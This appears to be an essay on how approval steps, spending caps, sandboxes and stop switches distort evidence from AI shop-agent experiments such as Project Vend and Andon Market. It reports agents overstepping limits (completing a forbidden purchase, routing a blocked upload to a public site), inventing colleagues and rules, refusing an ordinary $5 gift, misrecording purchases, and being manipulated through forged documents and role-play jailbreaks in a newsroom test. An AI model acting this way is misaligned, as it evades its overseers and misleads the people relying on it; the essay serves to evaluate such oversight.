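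An approval step catches considerably fewer bad deals when the approver shares the agent's blind spots. If an approver misses one bad deal in five, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it will block four-fifths of the agent's bad deals. But most of the bad deals an agent proposes look good to it, so a second copy of the same model is likely to approve them. The onion contract fits this pattern.

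The CEO's authority also rested only on instructions. Later, when the agents could buy from Amazon through a browser, the CEO ordered Claudius not to make one purchase because the CEO would handle it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. The CEO complained that this was the third time. In the earlier setup, Claudius had no means of paying, so it could not have bypassed human approval so easily.

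### Did the generosity move to refunds?

Discounts fell, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A discount gives up part of the revenue from a sale, while Anthropic counts refunds and credits as giving up all of it. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite its CEO.

Anthropic reports these changes as numbers of transactions, so the effect in dollars depends on where the shop started. Let D, F, R and C be the cost of discounts, free items, refunds and credits before the CEO arrived. If the average size of each stayed the same, then:

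cost afterwards = 0.2D + 0.5F + 3R + 2C

An 80% fall in discounts does not show whether total losses fell. They fell only if 0.8D + 0.5F was larger than 2R + C. For a shop that had been losing $100 to discounts and $20 to each of the other three, the total would fall from $160 to $130. If refunds and credits had each started at $40 instead, the total would rise from $200 to $230.

The figures fit the explanation that Claudius's generosity moved to a channel the CEO watched less closely, but they don't establish it. The business was growing, and more sales normally bring more refunds. If sales had tripled too, the rate of refunds per sale would not have changed. Some refunds presumably went to people whose orders arrived late or never came. Better evidence would be a list of customers who asked for a discount, didn't get one and received a refund soon afterwards.

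Agents sometimes respond to an obstacle by finding a riskier way around it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of its coding agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic reviewer blocked it. The obstacle was a technical fault rather than a refusal, but the agent's reaction suggests why experimenters who restrict one kind of action should also look at what the agent does instead.

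### The dismissal at Andon Market

Approval can also lead to an action that the agent would not have taken alone. In August 2026, news outlets reported that Luna, the Andon Market agent, had become the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The Next Web credits Katherine Li of Business Insider with the first report. The messages between Luna and the lab show that events were more complicated than the coverage suggested.

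The agent, Luna, wrote an employee handbook after the lab asked whether the shop had basic rules. Under the handbook's lateness policy, as reported in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday, but Luna excused each incident.

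Andon Labs eventually told the agent, Luna, to search its memory for the rules. After finding them, Luna proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not yet recommend dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file", but it offered to go further if the lab thought this was too lenient.

A staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline. According to *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (The Indian Express, 2026), which relays Time magazine's account of the logs, the staff member also asked Luna to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson admitted to Time that the question about fit was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

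People blocked what the agent attempted with the MacBooks, but here they helped create the attempt and then approved it. Without them, Luna would probably have gone on excusing the worker, at least for some time. Andon Labs concedes this in its own post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026): "we had to remind her to act".

The staff member told Luna about the earlier conversations and gave it a strong hint in the same exchange, so it isn't possible to tell which of them changed the recommendation. Sharing the conversations is defensible, because they were relevant and made dismissal easier to justify under the handbook, and any owner would pass them on to a manager. The exchange may also explain why the press accounts disagree. Pandey (2026) writes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna issued repeated warnings before recommending dismissal,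 which is hard to reconcile with Luna's statement that no formal step was on file.

The lab replayed the scenario with other models. The Star reports that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the staff member's messages, they mainly show how models respond to a superior whose preference is clear. A replay that kept the facts but left out that preference would be more informative.

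When Andon Market opened, the lab promised in a launch post quoted by Fortune that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The lab kept that promise, which was right for the worker, but the dismissal therefore can't show how an AI manager would treat staff if nobody reviewed its decisions. Petersson's comment that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier" suggests that this agent's more likely failure was inaction.

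Luna's smaller decisions are better evidence of what it does alone. By its own account, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval. That account needs checking, but some of the shop's mistakes support it. The Next Web reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. A person who approved every purchase, as in Project Vend, would probably have questioned the quantity, and the public would never have heard of the mistake.

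### How closely do approvers look?

A test with an approval step is a good guide to ordinary use only if ordinary approvers are about as careful as the experimenters. The best data on ordinary approvers come from Claude Code. Its experienced users tend to skip manual approval, which looks like growing trust, but Anthropic points out that Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some of these users may only have been adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

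Users who approve each action are usually close by. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to a summary of Anthropic's autonomy study on the site jc-aiwiki. An owner who has left an agent in charge of a shop would be much further from the work. But a user who is close by may still not pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

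This appears to be common, judging by the company's figures from August 2026. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, which could be sensible, since most such steps are safe. But they rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. Although some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, people evidently read plans more critically than commands.

Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a plainly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer, itself a model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

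Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The true figure for people working on their own projects could be considerably higher than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the start and the end.

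If the difference between reviewers is anything like this large, it could outweigh differences between agents. If an agent proposes 100 harmful purchases and the experimenters catch 90, 10 go through. With reviewers as inattentive as the paid testers, 86 would go through. A report that gave only completed purchases would make the same agent look more than eight times as harmful in the second case. The 90% catch rate is invented, because neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports how many bad proposals its staff missed.

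A shop owner who approves purchases would have less reason to tire than someone who approves commands. The shop might make a few orders a day, each with a price and a product that anyone can understand. In that respect, a proposed order is closer to a plan than to one of the hundreds of small steps in a coding session.

In ordinary use, the approver may not be a person. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic reviewer by default. Its results look far better than those of Seymour Cash, the AI CEO, probably because its task is easier. It checks whether an action is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and it doesn't discuss a customer's hardships with the agent. Seymour Cash's poor record is therefore not a reason to expect every model to be a lenient approver.

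### What experimenters let through

Andon Labs' staff probably paid more attention than most owners would. In August 2025 they could still read almost every customer interaction in their network, although the founders later said they were "probably missing some things" in the logs. They had designed the experiment to find misbehaviour and expected to publish what they found.

The experimenters also paid attention to different things than many owners would. They stopped an email that would have wasted the time of strangers at MIT, but the lab supplied the metal cubes that Claudius then sold at a loss. This was sensible because the money, unlike the strangers, was part of the experiment. Many owners would immediately notice a product priced below cost but might approve an odd email to a university. For an owner like that, Project Vend's first phase probably overstates how much money the agent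 would lose and understates how much trouble it would cause other people.

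## What do spending caps hide, and what incentives do they create?

A spending cap is reliable and takes little effort to run because, unlike an approval requirement, it doesn't depend on somebody paying attention. But people use the term for at least three different rules, and each leaves different information out of the results.

### Three rules that limit losses differently

A per-purchase cap blocks any payment above a set size. This limits the damage one payment can do, but it also rules out bulk orders, deposits and expensive equipment. The cap does not limit total spending, so an agent with a $100 cap can still lose $5,000 in fifty purchases. It may also be able to split a $300 order into three $100 payments, unless the software adds up payments to the same supplier.

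A total budget caps the agent's overall spending but still allows one disastrous purchase. Once the money is gone, the agent can't do anything that costs money, so a lab may learn a lot about how it spends its first $1,000 but very little about how it would trade after heavy losses.

A bankruptcy rule ends the business when its balance falls below zero. Project Vend's agent had a warning about such a rule in its instructions. The rule prevents only losses after the bankruptcy. Because it doesn't block any purchase in advance, the loss that causes the bankruptcy can be any size.

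Capping an agent's card limits only part of what it can lose if it can still make commitments that fall due later. A payment card normally declines a purchase that the account can't cover, so an agent usually ends up owing more than it has through commitments such as invoices, wages or the onion contract at Anthropic's shop. Borrowing also creates a debt that falls due later. Luna, the Andon Market agent, applied for credit while setting up the shop, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

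### Gambling with somebody else's money

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and two options. It can sell some gift boxes for a certain profit of $50. Or it can order $3,000 of T-shirts for a festival, with the invoice due afterwards. There is a 40% chance that the shirts sell for $5,000, a gain of $2,000, and a 60% chance that the festival falls through and the shirts are worthless, a loss of $3,000. On average the order loses money:

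(0.4 × $2,000) − (0.6 × $3,000) = −$1,000

But the agent has only $1,000 to lose. If it cares about its own balance and nothing else, the order looks profitable:

(0.4 × $2,000) − (0.6 × $1,000) = +$200

That is better than the certain $50, so the agent orders the shirts. The $1,200 difference is the expected cost to whoever covers the rest of the invoice, which could be the supplier or the lab. Company owners have the same incentive when limited liability protects them from the company's debts.

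The incentive becomes stronger as the agent's balance falls.

| Agent's balance | Value of the order to the agent | Expected cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | +$680 | $1,680 |
| $1,000 | +$200 | $1,200 |
| $2,000 | −$400 | $600 |
| $3,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

With more than $1,250, the agent would do better to take the $50. So a lab that gives its agent a small budget for safety may also give it more reason to gamble, if suppliers still offer it credit. The same agent could trade sensibly in its first month and recklessly in its sixth simply because it had lost money in between, a pattern economists call gambling for resurrection.

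A bankruptcy rule can weaken the incentive, because a bankrupt agent also loses whatever it would have earned later. If those earnings are worth V, the safe option is worth $50 + V, and the order is worth $200 + 0.4V, since the business survives only 40% of the time. The safe option is better if V exceeds $250. That deterrent disappears if the lab would refill the account and let the agent carry on.

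If experimenters add a $100 cap per purchase that also applies to orders on credit, the T-shirt order fails, so the agent sells the gift boxes and makes $50. Its accounts look the same as those of an agent that would never have considered the shirts. Experimenters could use a log of attempted orders to tell the two apart, but an agent that knows about the cap may not try to order the shirts.

The cap also changes which gambles are attractive. The agent could still order $100 of shirts, with a 40% chance of gaining about $67 and a 60% chance of losing $100. That order is worth about −$33 on average, and the agent can afford the whole loss, so even an agent that cares only about its own balance would turn it down. The agent would be choosing not to order, but that choice would depend on the cap, because without it the same agent with the same goal would order $3,000 of shirts.

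### Do language models respond to these incentives?

A language model has no savings, so limited liability matters only if the model treats the balance in its instructions as something to protect or increase. The DX Terminal Pro trading test offers some evidence on this, because its developers tried many ways of describing gains and losses to the agents before letting them trade real money.

Over the 21 days of the live test, users deposited more than 5,000 ether, and the 3,505 agents traded about $20 million. Every agent used the same version of Qwen3, an open-weight model. Each agent ran 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time it had to buy, sell or do nothing. Software then checked each trade against limits on size, tokens and slippage. An agent could not borrow or withdraw money, so the user's deposit was its total budget, and the user bore all losses.

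Barton and colleagues revised the agents' prompt 24 times over about three weeks before launch, replaying 3,000 saved situations to compare versions. One revision moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee on every trade from the eighth paragraph to the first, without changing the fee or the wording. The share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In one test population, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. The team reduced that share to below 10% by describing the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price movements of 10% to 50%.

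Another of these tests, closer to the T-shirt example, used a market that periodically eliminated its least valuable token and compensated the holders, which limited their losses. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holding could have paid better. The prompt had emphasised the crash. After the team rewrote it to begin with the compensation, the share of money that agents put into tokens rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test population.

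These agents did respond to protection against losses, but only when the prompt made the protection prominent. An agent with a total budget might likewise ignore that somebody else will cover its debts, unless its instructions draw attention to it. Barton and colleagues varied how they described the payoffs, not who would bear a loss. Their results therefore make it plausible that a language model would take the T-shirt gamble, but they don't show that one would.

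The tests also suggest that telling an agent about a cap can raise its spending. Some agents read the phrase "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept adjusting their holdings to reach it. A shop agent that knows it may spend up to $100 per purchase might likewise start spending close to $100 each time. Agents also invented limits. In one test population, agents cited an invented rule, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. After the team removed law-like wording from the prompt, the figure fell to 3%. An agent that holds back may therefore be following a rule it invented rather than the experimenters' cap or good judgement.

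### What the trading caps left open

The trade-size cap limited each trade but not the number of trades. Agents on the most active setting traded in 16.8% of their cycles, or about 50 to 60 times a day. If each trade used 5% of an agent's funds, the strictest cap available, a 2.3% fee would take roughly 6% or 7% of those funds every day. On the $20 million traded across the whole test, that fee comes to about $460,000.

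Caps on individual agents also did not limit what the agents did together. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. They couldn't communicate, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. A trade small enough to be harmless alone can move a market when more than a thousand agents make it.

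Barton and colleagues call the findings on herding and on users' profits observational, because users chose their own settings. Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners, but they may also have known more about trading. The most successful group was the 87 users who set the controls carefully and never used the chat, and only 41% of them finished in profit.

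The main reliability figure, a 99.9% settlement success rate, counts only trades that had already passed the checks. It is good evidence that the trading software worked, but it can't show how often an agent attempted something that a cap then blocked. Readers would need that number to judge how the agents might behave without the caps.

### A shop whose owner pays the bills

The stakes at Andon Market look larger than a trader's deposit, but Luna bears much less of them. Luna's supposed cap is $100,000. Observer reports that the lab also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which alone could cost it $270,000, almost three times the cap.

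In September 2026, after about five months, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about that much for the use of its models.

A balance of $60,000 suggests that the shop could survive for several more months, but the account can't have covered all of its costs. If the revenue went into the same account, Luna spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. Observer reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) gives wages of $22 to $24 an hour, so their pay over the same period would be at least $38,000. Rent and wages together exceed $75,000, without counting stock. Andon Labs must have paid for some of this separately, unless the staff worked far fewer hours than "full-time" suggests.

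Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says that Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover rent and operations for three years, although it wrongly calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic. The early loss figures seem to leave out these costs. The Star reported a loss of $13,000 about two weeks after the store opened, which matches the difference between the $15,000 spent on stock and the $2,000 in sales that Good Morning America reported.

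By a rough estimate, rent, wages, the AI bill and the first $15,000 of stock add up to about $110,000 over five months. An owner who started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had to pay all of that would have had about $10,000 left, before paying the painters and the contractor who built the shelves. So if Luna's business had to cover its own costs, as in the unlimited condition, it might well have gone bankrupt by the autumn. With the lab's support, the shop can continue for the rest of the lease.

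Luna's forecasts were too optimistic. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports Luna's prediction that it could make a profit within three months. Luna later estimated monthly revenue of $6,000 to $8,000 against costs of $14,300, but actual revenue averaged about $4,000 a month. bzh.life reports that Luna put the break-even point at about $500 a day and that the shop took in roughly a quarter of that.

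The founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative, SFist reports, and they told KTVU that a profit within three months was unlikely but might become feasible with better models. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the founders had switched it to Claude Fable 5 by July, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The remaining balance therefore reflects the work of at least two models, and a later profit might come from a better model, a more established shop or both. As of September the shop was still unprofitable, as were the lab's café, vending machines and radio stations, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

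This is a sensible way to run an experiment meant to gather information. But the founders hope to keep Luna in charge for the full three years regardless of what it earns, which removes the deterrent in the T-shirt example. If the agent will keep its shop even after a disastrous order, placing one doesn't put its future earnings at risk.

It is unclear whether Luna reasons this way. In its post about running the shop, Luna wrote that curious visitors would not sustain a three-year lease and that it would be responsible if the shop failed. An agent that believed this would have reason to be careful. But the post was a public defence of the experiment, so it is weak evidence of how Luna makes decisions.

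The lab's wage guarantee may also affect how Luna manages people. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the worker's pay. etailment reports that Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning and was generous with time off. If the lab pays the wages, this generosity takes little from Luna's balance beyond lost sales. A shop owner with $10,000 left and payroll due on Friday might be stricter, or might cut everybody's hours. But Luna might have been just as lenient in that position, since Claude models running Anthropic's shop gave away plenty of money that did count against their balance.

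### What can an agent do with $5?

An experimenter who wants the agent to face real consequences, without funding a whole shop, could use a sum too small to hurt anyone. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a paper for the joke conference SIGBOVIK, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven AI agents the details of a real prepaid card with $5 on it. They told each agent that the money was a gift and asked the agent to spend it however it liked.

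Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three chose to give the money to charity. The card capped losses at $5, and the agents had permission to spend the full amount, so an agent weighing gains and losses would have had little reason to refuse.

The refusals had nothing to do with the amount. One agent wrote that it had no use for purchases, another advised the researchers to freeze the card, and a third concluded that they were trying to use a stolen one. They would presumably have refused $5,000 for the same reasons. So the refusals don't show that these seven agents are financially cautious or that they would refuse money in a different setting. Cesarano and colleagues point out that Claude models refused the gift but ran Anthropic's shop, where buying stock was part of the job.

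The experiment is more informative about whether an agent can and will pay. In one trial, a cookie notice covered the card fields, and the agent had to zoom out to dismiss it. One of the three donors chose the Wikimedia Foundation but asked a person to complete the payment, which took a postdoc fifteen minutes, worth about $10. Another filled in the form and then asked whether to click the final button. Experimenters can find problems like these as easily with $5 as with $5,000, and should probably do so before giving an agent the larger sum.

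Very small sums reveal much less about an agent's judgement. An agent with $5 doesn't need to compare suppliers or keep money back for rent. The agents also had no goal beyond spending the money. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so even the choice of charity is hard to interpret. An agent with access to a security researcher's chat history gave to a digital rights group, while the same agent without it gave to Doctors Without Borders. The history may have caused the difference, or the agent might have chosen differently on a second try even with the same history.

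### When caps are missing or don't work

There are real cases of agents running without effective caps, but the spending was on the AI models themselves, not on goods that the agents bought. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of such unexpected bills between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop.

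Loops of this kind were the most common cause in Khan's wider collection of 110 reports and requests. An agent keeps retrying a failed task and pays a few cents for each attempt until somebody notices the bill. A total budget would stop this, but a cap per purchase would not, because every payment is tiny.

Khan found no case of anyone preventing an overrun before a user paid for it. That is unsurprising in a collection of overruns, since a cap that works produces no complaint. Khan also looked for projects where people had reported such problems, and says the collection can't show how common they are. It does show that such losses recur across many different systems when nothing limits total spending.

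Several popular systems can limit how many steps an agent takes. Some developers relied on this to control costs, but a step limit doesn't cap spending. In Khan's tests, agents with only a step limit spent up to about 14 times the intended budget, because some models use far more text per step than others. That budget was only about half a cent, so a single long answer could exceed it. The multiple would probably be smaller with a realistic budget.

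Other caps fail when several agents share them. Suppose three agents check a shared balance of $100 at the same moment, and each then spends $80. Together they spend $240. Khan reproduced this fault, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. When the software made each agent wait its turn to check and spend, they overspent in none of 30 runs. A lab that gives one shop to a team of agents should test for this fault before calling its budget a hard limit.

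Model bills are also easy to leave out of a field test's results. At Andon Market, a loop that wasted $2,000 on model use would appear on the lab's bill from Anthropic but leave the shop's balance unchanged, so anyone judging Luna by that balance would miss the loss.

A cap can also be so strict that the agent never starts. Khan's own software sets aside a cautious estimate of each call's cost before allowing it. With a cap of about half a cent, the estimate exceeded the whole budget, so the software blocked the first call. In all 30 runs, it recorded no overspending and the agent did no work.

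## What is lost when accounts, suppliers and customers are stand-ins?

An agent that emails a stand-in supplier still has to decide whom to write to, what to order and how much to offer, and researchers can read those decisions in the log. But they can't see how a real supplier would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

### How real counterparties behave

Real suppliers often turn small customers down or don't reply. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, lists "vendors who ghost me" among the problems of running a real shop. When the Stockholm café's agent applied for outdoor seating, the police sent back its invented sketch for revision, according to the lab's account quoted by Willison. A mock police website would have recorded the same bad sketch, but would have rejected it only if the experimenters had thought to program a rejection.

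Some customers lie when they complain. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026) describes a ceramics firm whose customer requested a refund with a photo of a smashed mug. The owner suspected that AI had made the image, because the fragments wouldn't have formed a whole mug. She asked for more pictures and got no reply. An agent in her place would have to weigh the risk of paying a cheat against the risk of insulting an honest customer, who might complain publicly.

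A real account can also get its owner into trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Shadow bribery market inside Amazon preys on desperate sellers* (2026) describes how Amazon suspended the merchant Jack Nekhala over an alleged breach of its review policy and froze $90,000 of his money. A stranger then offered to bribe an Amazon employee to get it back, and Nekhala reported the offer. Few experimenters would think to include such an offer in a sandbox to test how an agent responds. A sandbox also lacks legal consequences. The Stockholm agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, PYMNTS reports. Real regulators could hold the company responsible for the impersonation, whereas with a sandboxed email account it would only have been logged.

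Experimenters can build some of these difficulties into a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* includes suppliers who overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, late deliveries, trusted suppliers that go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, still turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over the simulated year, across five runs. But the lab added these features because of what it had learned from its real vending machines, and might not have known what to add without them.

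### Who was the wholesaler?

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius could search the real web, but its sandboxed emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs. Claudius had been told only that the lab's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. Andon Labs therefore acted as supplier, workforce and help desk.

The evidence about Claudius's choice of goods is still fairly good under this arrangement, because Claudius was responding to real requests and basing its responses on real searches. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. After a joking request for a tungsten cube, it began dealing in "specialty metal items". Another employee's suggestion led it to start a pre-order service that it called "Custom Concierge".

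Claudius could have made two of its mistakes with customers no matter who was answering its wholesale emails. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it also told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

The test shows very little about dealing with real suppliers, because Andon Labs stood in for them. Finding a company that sells Chocomel is easier than persuading it to open an account for an AI, accept a tiny order and deliver on time. The vending machine held about ten products per slot, so many wholesalers would probably have found its orders too small. Anthropic doesn't report whether Andon Labs ever refused an order, raised a price or sent the wrong goods. The shop's losses are harder to classify, because its sales were real but its costs depended on what the lab charged.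 A tougher wholesaler would have increased them, and one open to bargaining might have reduced them.

### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, during the first phase, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Futurism adds that customers had been complaining about unfilled orders, and that Claudius emailed the lab's management about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone". A co-founder replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated a phone call and that the lab had no main office. Claudius insisted that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address.

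The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius reacted with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noted that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security, which never took place, where it was told that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

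Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, and it does not conclude that the deceptive parts of the setup were the cause. Nobody ran a second Claudius with an accurate description of its surroundings for comparison. Agents also invent colleagues in much calmer circumstances. Andon Labs reports that when Petersson asked another of its vending agents who set the prices, the agent described a pricing team and then gave four names.

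The sandbox affected how far the episode could go. If Claudius had been able to send real email, it could have asked other companies to restock the fridge, and one might have turned up. The security team would have received a stream of confused messages from Claudius, and might have ended the confusion with a short reply or made it worse. Researchers have a record of what Claudius attempted but cannot tell which of these would have happened.

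### Customers who wanted to break the shop

Claudius's customers, who all worked for Anthropic, started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Andon Labs usually saw several such attempts a day at each site across the vending machine network. The lab welcomes this as a way to crowdsource safety testing but says it may sacrifice some realism. If models realize how unusual their situation is, the lab may look for less hostile places to put them.

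Customers like these are useful for estimating how often an agent gives in to a trick, but they are a poor guide to how often anybody will try one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent falls for one trick in five. In an office where 50 of every 100 customers try one, it falls for tricks from 10 of them. In a street shop where only 2 of every 100 try one, it falls for 0.4 on average, so the office figure would overstate the shop's problem by a factor of 25.

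That correction assumes that strangers use the same tricks as office pranksters, and some will use better ones. Media Drum World mentions an operation that filed more than $1 million in refund claims using altered photos of damaged home goods. An Anthropic employee who persuaded an agent to hand over a tungsten cube did it for fun, but a professional who finds a trick that works will use it again.

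### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff were tiring of tricking Claudius, so the company lent it to the *Wall Street Journal*, calling the newsroom an adversarial environment that Anthropic didn't control. Stern (2025) describes the three weeks in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which To Vima carries in full. The shop was a cabinet with a fridge attached and no locks or sensors, so it relied on people's honesty and on Stern, who stocked it by hand.

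The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a few journalists could talk to it. Then nearly 70 joined the Slack channel. After more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague, Rob Barry, then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, and all prices fell to zero. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which arrived and were given to staff. It soon had a deficit of more than $1,000, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

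After a week, the second version arrived with a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and the AI chief executive Seymour Cash. It rejected price cuts for a while. Long then produced a PDF that appeared to show the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide "fun, joy and excitement". She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Cash discussed the matter with Claudius, accepted both suspensions and made everything free again.

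Anthropic and Andon Labs said that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the models ordinary Claude users get. For either reason, an ordinary deployment could go better than this one.

The journalists also had no reason to hold back. They knew the shop was an experiment, they could watch each other's successes in a shared channel, and forging a document carried no penalty and could give them a good story. In Britain, a customer who told similar lies to a shop's computer system to get money could be committing fraud. The newsroom test is therefore strong evidence that these agents would believe a forged document from a determined person. It is much weaker evidence of how much they would lose in an ordinary office, where most people only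 want to buy a snack.

About 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried something similar with a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead, but was overwhelmed by dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything the night before the event. One rejected letter doesn't show that agents have learned to spot forgeries. The muddled orders are probably more relevant to ordinary businesses, since a crowd of honest customers could cause the same problem.

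### Simulated customers are too easy

Replacing people with models tends to overstate how well an agent performs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated customers, all of whom dealt with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

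Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, whereas people left things out and got annoyed. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. The people were also stand-ins, paid to play a role. Customers who had really lost a booking might have been even harder to deal with.

Researchers can't correct simulated results by subtracting 14 points from each one, because the error varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from four countries, found that simulated customers made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 points. Checking the simulator first may not help. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three existing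 sets of checks all failed to detect when a simulated user was biased towards one agent, even though this bias changed the agents' scores and rankings.

### Real goods among colleagues

Anthropic used fewer stand-ins in a marketplace that it ran for a week in December 2025, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees volunteered to let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic stresses that it does not think people should deploy agents this way.

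The company ran four copies of the market at once and kept secret which copy's deals would be carried out. In that copy, every agent used the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

In two of the other markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same person for $65. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

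No goods changed hands in those two markets. This matters less than it did for Claudius's wholesaler, because the agents bargained over real belongings for real owners, and the owners didn't know which market was real until they had answered the survey. The prices are reasonable evidence about how the models negotiate. But they can't show whether a buyer would have complained on seeing the bike, or whether one model's deals would have fallen through more often.

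The bigger limitation is that the participants were volunteers from one company, spending money their employer had given them. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. One employee asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice. Anyone who handed over a damaged snowboard would have had to face the buyer at work, which must have discouraged cheating. Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices. Among strangers, the same instruction might win better prices or drive buyers away.

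## What goes unseen when a person can stop the agent?

A stop switch avoids the problems of stand-ins, because the agent can keep its real suppliers, customers and money until somebody stops it. But people stop agents selectively. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. An operator watching a shop would presumably do the same, stopping the agent in the weeks that look worst and letting it run in the others.

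### Failures that take time

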